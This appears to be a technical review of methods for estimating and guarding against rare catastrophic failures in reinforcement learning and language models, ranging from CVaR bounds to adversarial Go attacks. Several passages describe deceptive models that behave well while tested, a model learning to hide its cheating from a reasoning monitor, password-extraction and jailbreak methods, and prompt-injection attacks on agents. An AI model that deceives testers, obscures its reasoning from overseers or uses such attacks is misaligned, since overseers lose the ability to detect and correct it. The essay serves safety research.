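The minimum amount of data that any algorithm needs to learn to maximise CVaR grows as the risk level $\alpha$ shrinks. Wang and colleagues prove this with two actions that are hard to tell apart. Both earn 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail. The riskier action fails with probability $\alpha$, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its outcomes are all zeros and its CVaR is 0. The safer action fails with probability $\alpha-\delta$, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its outcomes includes some successes and its CVaR is $\delta/\alpha$.

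Telling two such failure rates apart takes roughly $\alpha/\delta^2$ trials. If the learner has to detect a CVaR gap of $g=\delta/\alpha$, this becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{(g\alpha)^2}=\frac{1}{\alpha g^2}.$$

The table shows the result for a gap of 0.1, leaving out constant factors.

| Risk level | Failure rates to tell apart | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% and 4.5% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.09% | 100,000 |
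| 1 in a million | 1 and 0.9 in a million | 100 million |

*Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) cites the same minimum for reinforcement learning in general. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that in certain discounted problems the data required grows with $1/\alpha^2$. In those problems, lowering the risk level from 5% to 0.1% takes 2,500 times as much data instead of 50 times.

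Training directly for the worst case, with no risk level, still requires many samples when some transitions are rare. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) considers risk levels below $p_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest transition in the environment, where iterated CVaR equals the worst case. The learner still needs at least about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of situations and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 situations, 10 actions and a rarest transition of one in a million, that is about a billion samples.

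This figure assumes a simulator that can start from any situation, but a robot in the real world has to reach a situation before it can learn about it. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that at small risk levels the number of runs needed also depends on the probability of reaching the most remote situation, because the worst outcomes may lie there.

These bounds describe the hardest problems, and most assume that the learner knows nothing about how situations resemble each other. They also assume that transitions occur at their natural frequencies. A developer can avoid these limits by changing those frequencies, assuming that the tail has a regular shape, or examining the network itself.

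### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common during testing and then corrects for the change. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the natural distribution $p$, and gives each run a weight of $p/q$. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the estimate of the failure rate from $N$ runs as

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{x_i\text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

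Suppose a failure occurs once in a million natural runs, and sampling from $q$ makes every version of it 100,000 times as common. About 100 of 1,000 runs then fail, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million, give or take 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to be that precise. Uesato and colleagues weighted failures the same way in their search for humanoid falls.

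For a language model, the altered distribution can come from a less safe copy of the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates unsafe versions of a model, samples their answers to a prompt, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing an answer that rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from altered models, and notes that the search can reveal specific ways the model can fail. A trainer could use those examples directly.

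Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without training a second one. They pause at intervals and shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. They use the model's internal representations to choose which answers to continue.

All these methods can miss a failure that the altered distribution rarely produces. If half of all failures have a cause that never arises under $q$, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the samples will not reveal the error. An unsafe copy of a model may also fail in different ways from the original. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, add that building a good $q$ usually requires the knowledge about failures that the test is meant to provide. It also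 means causing many failures, which is unacceptable if each one does real damage.

### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can't extrapolate from Policy A's successful runs to its failures, because every run scores 100 until one scores −500. With many real systems, testers can measure how close a run came to failure. A car that didn't crash may have come within a metre of another car, and a language model that refused a harmful request still had some probability of answering it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate rare floods, uses the most extreme observations to predict still more extreme ones.

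Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the harmful output. If the output is a specific text, its probability can be calculated in one pass through the network, however small it is.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit.
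3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful output. But $-\log p$, in base 10, has halved from 6 to 3, so it is forecast to halve again to 1.5 for 10,000 prompts and to 0.75 for 100,000, which gives chances of about 3% and 18%.

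Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

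However, some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The fit depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can produce a different forecast. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and it gives the developer a forecast but no failing prompt to train on.

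Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, build extrapolation into training itself. They start from distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates quantiles of the return. With $N$ samples, the variance of an estimated quantile at level $\alpha$ is about

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N f^2},$$

where $f$ is the probability density at that quantile. In a thin tail $f$ is tiny, so the estimate is very noisy. If losses follow an exponential distribution, for example, estimating the loss exceeded in 0.1% of runs takes about 50 times as much data as the loss exceeded in 5%.

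They therefore estimate ordinary returns from samples and replace the tail with a smooth curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. For losses beyond a high threshold, the probability that the excess is greater than $x$ is

$$\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ means losses have an upper limit. A theorem from the 1970s shows that the tails of most common distributions approach this form as the threshold rises. The algorithm fits the curve for each situation and action, then draws from it whenever an update requires a value from the tail. Its policies outperformed those of other risk-averse algorithms on several benchmark tasks with rare risks.

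The fitted curve reduces noise but contains little information about failures that never occurred in training, because the algorithm fits it to the upper quantiles that the network predicts. If training never included icy roads, a curve fitted to near misses on dry roads will describe only accidents on dry roads.

### Estimates from inside the network

Some failures give no warning in a model's outputs. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts without a clue to the year would show no near misses, so importance sampling could find that clue only by chance. But the network must contain some mechanism that recognises the year, and researchers might be able to find it.

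The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how to estimate a probability from such mechanisms. Suppose a detector marks an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $0.01^{20}=10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because the probability would be 1% if one cause activated all 20 features together.

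The centre's basic method models the inputs with a normal distribution, calculates how each layer of the network changes the mean and the correlations, and uses the result to estimate the probability that the detector at the end responds. A trainer could then adjust the network to lower this probability without ever finding an input that causes a catastrophe. The approximation gets less accurate after the first non-linear layer because the activations are no longer normally distributed. Methods that instead learn the important features tend to learn ones that explain typical behaviour. They may therefore miss a feature for lethality, since it could be vital for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. The centre also says that nobody yet knows how to build the detector.

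Even rough estimates of how often a model fails could help against deception. A deceptive model that tries to behave well during tests will probably still misbehave occasionally, perhaps too rarely for testers to notice. The centre expects harmless models to cause catastrophes by accident far less often than that, so an estimate could be wrong by a large factor and still distinguish the two.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling on small models of one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token after a random input, such as a string of Python code or Spanish words. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated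 these probabilities from only 65,536 runs of the model.

Their better importance sampler takes a random walk through possible inputs, proposing to replace one token at each step and favouring inputs that raise the model's score for the target token. Their main method that uses the model's internals, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the final activations from $n$ inputs and splits each into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$ and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

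Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling generally did better. One reason may be that the recombination assumes $a$ and $b$ are independent, while the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias. Suppose $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $b$ is 0 when $a$ is 0 and 1 otherwise. The two are uncorrelated, and $a=1$ never occurs with $b=0$, but recombining them would give that pair a probability of 1/9.

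Wu and Hilton still prefer to pursue methods based on internals. An importance sampler has to find failing inputs, so training a model to lower the sampler's estimate amounts to adversarial training and carries the same risk of missing some failures. Training against an estimate from internals could in principle correct a failure that no one has found. But the Alignment Research Center has acknowledged that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling, and AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of its research agenda, lists new methods for Wu and Hilton's test as an open problem.

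### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum keep Jones and colleagues' straight-line forecasting method and change the model to suit it. They first work out why the method's forecast of the worst score differs from the worst score in deployment.

| Part of the error | Cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Fitting a line to a few top scores and comparing it with a random maximum | Too high on average |
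| Curvature | The tail bends away from a straight line | Too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, too low if heavier |
| Occupancy | Deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of task that the test set missed | Too low |
| Remainder | Irregular tails, or scores with an upper limit | Either direction |

The rank error arises for almost all practical test and deployment sizes. It tends to make forecasts too high, which is the safer direction, and this fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% were too low. Training can't remove the cause of the rank error, but it can change the other three parts.

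The occupancy error is the most dangerous. If 0.15% of tasks are of a hazardous kind, a test set of 100 has an 86% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and a line through those scores can fit perfectly but give no information about the hazardous tasks.

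To reduce these errors, Schwarzer and Niekum split a pool of training tasks at random into a small "test set" and a large "deployment set". They fit the line to the small set, compare it with the highest scores $Y^{(j)}$ in the large one, and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the forecastability loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_j w_j\big(\hat Q_\theta(y_j)-Y_\theta^{(j)}\big)^2$$

$\hat Q_\theta(y_j)$ is the line's prediction for the $j$th-highest score, and the weights $w_j$ give equal importance to each tenfold increase in deployment size. Each training step uses a new split, because with a fixed split the model just memorised which tasks were in which set.

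This loss rewards a predictable tail, even if the tail is large. If the forecast is too high, a model can reduce the error by failing more. Schwarzer and Niekum found that models often did this, and they give the example of a language model told to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of revealing the password, and the actual chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%, so the forecast was accurate but the model was worse at keeping the secret. In their main experiments, they therefore block any part of an update that would raise the risk on a task.

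The main password experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Most prompts were hand-designed attempts to extract the password, and a few were much stronger attacks found by an optimisation algorithm. The other experiment trained a policy to cross an 8-by-8 grid. Most grids had no traps, but 0.15% had many. The comparison methods were correcting the forecast without changing the model, and ordinary fine-tuning to reduce risk on the same tasks. The table shows improvements over the original model.

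| Measure | Forecast correction only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Forecastability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords: squared forecast error | Less than 20× | Less than 20× | About 60× |
| Grid: squared forecast error | 6× | 15× | 14× |
| Grid: squared forecast error, with correction added | – | 26× | 52× |
| Grid: largest regret | – | 2.6× | 3.5× |
| Grid: average return | – | 1.18× | 1.27× |

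The errors are squared, so a 60-fold improvement means the typical error fell about eightfold. In the password game, forecastability training and ordinary fine-tuning both lowered the worst chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Forecastability training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over 100 times less than fine-tuning did, as measured by KL divergence.

These results don't show that training can correct failures it has never sampled. The training pools contained strong attacks and trapped grids, and the final tests used new passwords and layouts of the same kinds. With this method, evaluators can learn more about the resulting model's failures from a small test set, but this may not hold for a kind of failure missing from the training pools as well as the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed a million real chatbot conversations and found that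 the shape of the tail varied greatly with what they measured, such as toxicity or answer length, so no single correction will suit every kind of failure.

### When mistakes become rarer but costs grow

The shape of the tail matters most when failures differ greatly in cost. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, December 2026) reported on 25,400 sessions in which coding agents worked for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 1% for 20%. If costs followed an exponential distribution, these shares would be about 33% and 6%.

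A Pareto distribution and a cutoff Pareto both fit the data much better than an exponential. Under the Pareto, the probability that a session costs more than $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$. The cutoff Pareto is similar at lower costs, but beyond some cost $L$ the probability falls exponentially. In a deployment with 10,000 times as many sessions, or about 254 million, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the Pareto.

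The gap is so wide because the largest value grows much faster with the number of sessions under a Pareto than under a cutoff Pareto. Under a Pareto, the typical maximum over $n$ sessions is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so with $a=1.5$, 10,000 times as many sessions would multiply it by about 460. Under a cutoff Pareto, every tenfold increase in sessions adds less than $2.3L$ to the typical maximum.

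Scheurer and colleagues argue that the total harm from AI models can grow even if newer models misbehave less often, as their developers report. Evaluations and training mostly target common failures that do little harm, and these can become rarer while severe incidents continue or get worse. AI agents caused the most serious misalignment incidents so far in 2026. Suppose a million sessions contain 1,000 mistakes that cost $10 each and one that costs $40,000, for a total of $50,000. If training removes 90% of the small mistakes, the total falls by only 18%, to $41,000. If more capable agents also get access to more valuable systems and the large mistake now costs $80,000, the total rises to $81,000.

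More sessions like the existing ones would help decide between the curves only if some cost well over $L$. If the curves are otherwise the same, the cutoff Pareto predicts 37% as many sessions above $L$ as the Pareto does, and 5% as many above $3L$. If the Pareto predicts 20 sessions above $3L$, the cutoff Pareto predicts one, so counting them would show which curve is right. Apollo could get such data sooner by pooling records with companies that run far more agents, as long as they report every costly session and the total number of sessions. News reports would be unsuitable because the largest losses are the most likely to become public, which makes any tail look heavier.

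Knowing what causes a cutoff would also help. An agent that can reach only a test server can't destroy more than the server is worth, so its losses have a ceiling no matter what curve fits the smaller ones. Researchers could give agents in a simulated company access to increasingly valuable systems and check whether the largest losses grow with the value of those systems. If they do, the cutoff in Apollo's data reflects the permissions its agents had, and it will rise when a developer grants more.

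## Whether protection holds outside the conditions it was trained on

Each method of protecting against worst-case failures covers only a limited set of cases, and deployment can go outside that set. For example, an agent that gains access to more valuable systems after training can cause failures that its trainers never saw. CVaR covers the runs that the trainer samples, a cap covers the training prompts, and a robust method covers its stated range of environments. Minimax regret covers the levels a simulator can build, and adversarial training covers the attacks its adversary finds.

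Researchers disagree about how far protection extends beyond the training conditions. A policy might learn a general skill from the failures it trains on, or only how to handle those failures and close copies of them. The answer seems to depend on what changes after training: the data, the opponent, the policy itself or the accuracy of the reward.

### New data from the same groups

The mildest change in conditions is a fresh sample from the groups already named in training. Group DRO, which moves training weight towards the worst-off group, can fail even here. Sagawa and Hashimoto tested it on a task that involved recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rarest group. On new photographs from the worst group, the network was right about 41% of the time after ordinary training, and about as often after group DRO.

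The network had fitted nearly every training photograph, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost no differences between groups to act on. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the network from memorising the rare group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy then rose to about 87%, while ordinary training with the same penalty stayed below 40%.

Sagawa and Hashimoto also tried a less literal criterion, which adds an allowance to each group's training loss:

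$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \Big\{L_g(\pi)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and the designer chooses the constant $C$. A group with 100 examples gets ten times the allowance of a group with 10,000, because the smaller group's training loss is a less reliable predictor of its loss on new data. The adjustment helped on one of the two image tasks.

A later method, *DORO* (2021), relaxes the worst case in another way. It ignores the small fraction of examples with the highest losses, since many of these may be mislabelled, and guards against the worst distribution of the rest. This makes training more stable, but trainers have to choose the fraction carefully. For example, discarding the worst 1% of policy A's runs would discard all its failures.

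### New opponents

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. The best programs play far better than any human, and opponents can only make legal moves. The game is also zero-sum, so good average play and good worst-case play don't conflict in principle.

Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent plays badly in general and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. This works because KataGo misjudges whether the ring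 is safe. Human experts can copy this "cyclic" attack, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

Tseng and colleagues, who worked with the research institute FAR.AI, tested three defences. In the table, "visits" is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo needs about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Wins by the original attack | Wins by new attacks |
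|---|---|---|
| None | 97% at 4,096 visits | – |
| Practice from hand-written cyclic positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 visits against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions based on the attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This completely stopped the original attacker, but not new versions of it. The project website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an attacker fine-tuned against the May 2023 network won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that another attacker won 27% of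 games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. By May 2024, Wu had added positions from both of these attacks, yet a new attacker won 56% of games at the same number of visits. The attackers differ, so these figures don't show that the network got weaker, but they do show that it was still vulnerable to new attacks after another year of training on such positions.

One of the new attacks was not cyclic. It led KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then prevented KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits and was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

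For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker. They then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defended program's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a cyclic attack. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. The training had therefore made attacks harder without teaching KataGo to judge rings of stones in general.

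The third experiment tested whether the weakness came from using convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why they misjudge a ring that spans it. But a transformer, which can compare distant points directly, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its errors.

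Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer layers. They played each network against the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. Architecture evidently matters, but the attacker in this test had not been trained against the mixed network. The transformer in Tseng and colleagues' experiment also lost few games to the original attacker, until they trained a new version of the attacker against it.

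The weakness may still exist in 2026. In August, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, quoted eight-time world champion Ke Jie as saying that a person can beat the top programs by playing deliberately weak and chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He gave no win rates, so this is much weaker evidence than the controlled matches.

### Later fine-tuning

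Developers often train a finished model further, for example on mathematics or code. Even harmless training data can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to prepare the model for such changes in advance. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximises the reward of the worst policy near the one in training:

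$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\rho$$

$Q$ is the model after someone has fine-tuned it. In earlier robust methods the adversary altered the environment or the data, but here it alters the policy. The limit $\rho$ applies to the average change across prompts, so $Q$ can differ a lot from the original model on a few prompts if it differs little on the rest.

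Suppose one model always gives answers that score 0.9. Another scores 1.0 on 90% of its answers and 0.2 on the other 10%, for a mean of 0.92. Ordinary training selects the second because its mean is higher. If fine-tuning later raises the share of bad answers to 30%, the second model's mean drops to 0.76, while the first model has no bad answers for fine-tuning to make more common.

FRPO doesn't need to train any of the neighbouring policies. For a fixed strength of caution $\lambda$, the inner minimum leads to the same exponential formula as a soft KL set:

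$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]$$

The algorithm samples several answers to each prompt, as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does, and gives low-scoring answers exponentially more weight. At $\lambda=0.2$, an answer that scores 0.2 below the group's average gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches GRPO. The best $\lambda$ is roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, so it shrinks as the neighbourhood size $\rho$ grows.

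In one experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

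With $\lambda=2$, the model kept 22 points more of its mathematical accuracy than with GRPO and learned to code about as well. In another test, Mistral and Qwen models were trained to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned on general instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO versions kept more of their refusals, and for Mistral the advantage held across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings. Mistral still became less safe during the mathematics training, but more slowly.

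The max-min formula doesn't guarantee this protection in practice. Its radius $\rho$ limits the change in a whole answer, but the team chose $\lambda$ from measurements of the change per token, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.3. At 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer changes by about 10. A neighbourhood that large includes policies whose usual answer is one the original model gave once in 22,000 attempts, and sampling a handful of answers per prompt would almost never reveal it. The good results are therefore evidence about the kinds of fine-tuning that Sabbaghi and colleagues tried, all on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on harmful answers to remove a model's safeguards is a harder test.

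### Errors in the reward

The reward can also be wrong even when a policy meets the expected conditions. Tail objectives magnify such errors, because CVaR can multiply a run's weight by up to $1/\alpha$. Suppose a faulty reward model scores 1% of policy B's runs 600 points too low. B's mean falls only from 90 to 84, but its 5% CVaR falls from 90 to −30. That is below A's −20, so A now wrongly ranks above B on CVaR.

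Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse what happens when an adversary reverses some of the human comparisons from which a system learns its reward. The system makes $K$ runs, receives one comparison after each, and knows that at most $C$ of them are reversed. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, its total shortfall in CVaR is at most about

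$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the reward and $\kappa$ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. The first term comes from honest noise and the second from the reversed labels. Going from the plain mean to a risk level of 5% multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20. CVaR's weights average to one over all runs, which limits the effect of noise spread across them, but an adversary can concentrate its reversals on comparisons that affect the tail.

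Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve features the system still has little information about, since a false label there would move the estimate most. In a small simulated problem with 6,000 runs, 20 reversed labels and a risk level of 20%, this weighting roughly halved the total shortfall compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that assumed clean labels sometimes did better than both, but as reversals increased, its confidence range stopped containing the true reward.

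These are upper limits, so an improved algorithm might do better. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the number of false labels has a known limit. A neural reward model can make the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind, which a count of false labels doesn't capture.

Training can also teach a model to fail in ways the reward doesn't detect. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes training a model on programming tasks while a second model checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the team added a penalty for flagged reasoning and optimised strongly against it, the first model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The team therefore recommends against strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning. A cap or a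 CVaR objective that relied on the same check would also miss the hidden cheating, because it would count only the cheating that the model wrote about.

### Wider sets, continual search and larger models

Defenders of these methods can answer that the sets were too small. The Go results partly support this, because training against any fixed attack took little computing power and usually worked. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck is finding the attacks. Over the nine rounds, this took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Wu doubts that listing cases will be enough. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, he noted that the number of different cyclic fights is combinatorially large, and that an attacker stops exploring once it finds one that works. The attack it finds is therefore a poor guide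 to the rest.

Widening the set of changes that training prepares a model for can also reduce protection. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 prepared the model for more drastic changes than training with a $\lambda$ of 2, but the model trained with 0.1 kept 10 points less accuracy after fine-tuning. Very cautious training probably makes the model fit a few bad answers too closely and learn less from the others.

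Paulus and colleagues found that the protection from training an attacker and defender together carried over to other search methods. They ran established attacks directly on the finished Qwen model, so the attacks could adapt to it. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, fell from 45.0% for the original model to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for strings of tokens that often look like nonsense, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Protection was weaker against GCG, which was less similar to the readable attacks used in training. Developers can also keep searching for failures after release and retrain the model as new ones appear.

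*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites hidden instructions until they get past an AI agent's defences, objects to training a detector on its attacks because an attacker can run the same search against each updated detector. The most robust systems in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a rule of this kind could let an agent take a payment address only from the user, however persuasive a web page might be. Such a rule also protects against attacks nobody has found yet, provided that they need an input from a forbidden source.

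Continual search also depends on how quickly the developer responds to the failures it finds. It suits failures that are easy to recover from, such as a lost game of Go. If the first failure in use is irreversible, the developer learns from it too late to prevent the harm.

A third possibility is that larger models keep their protection better, but the evidence is mixed. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost less of their safety training for the same amount of change. In Go, greater strength did not remove the flaw. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the original attacker won 97% of games against undefended KataGo in one test, and still won 72% when KataGo examined over 2,000 times as many positions, or ten million per move.

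Extra search helped much more after adversarial training. The fresh attacker's win rate against the nine-round defence fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, so computing power and training on failures may reinforce each other. An attacker can respond by using more computing power too, and the amount needed rose roughly in proportion to the defended program's search. When that search increased fourfold, training an attacker to beat the program took slightly more than four times as much computing power.

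### A test with fresh attackers

A decisive test would measure how much compute a successful attack requires as defences improve. Researchers would train several copies of one model with the same total compute, some for average performance and others with increasing amounts of protection. They would then freeze the copies and hand them to a separate team that had not seen the training attacks. The team would train new attackers using, say, 1%, 5% and 25% of the compute spent on the defence, and record how often each attacker succeeded.

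If the resources an attacker needs for a given success rate grew much faster than the resources the defender uses, the policies would be learning something general. The defender would be patching cases one at a time if the attacker's needs hardly grew. Go is a good place to start testing this because its rules determine who won. Tests of language models would have to replace the reward model used in training with human judges or direct checks of what the agent did, because reusing the reward model would repeat its errors and miss the same failures.

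The researchers should also test the copies under changes that involve no attacker, because a model protected only against new attackers might still stop refusing harmful requests after a day of training on school mathematics. They could leave some groups of users out of training, and fine-tune every copy on several new tasks after the protection is in place. They would choose these changes before training but keep them secret from the trainers, who could otherwise include them in training.
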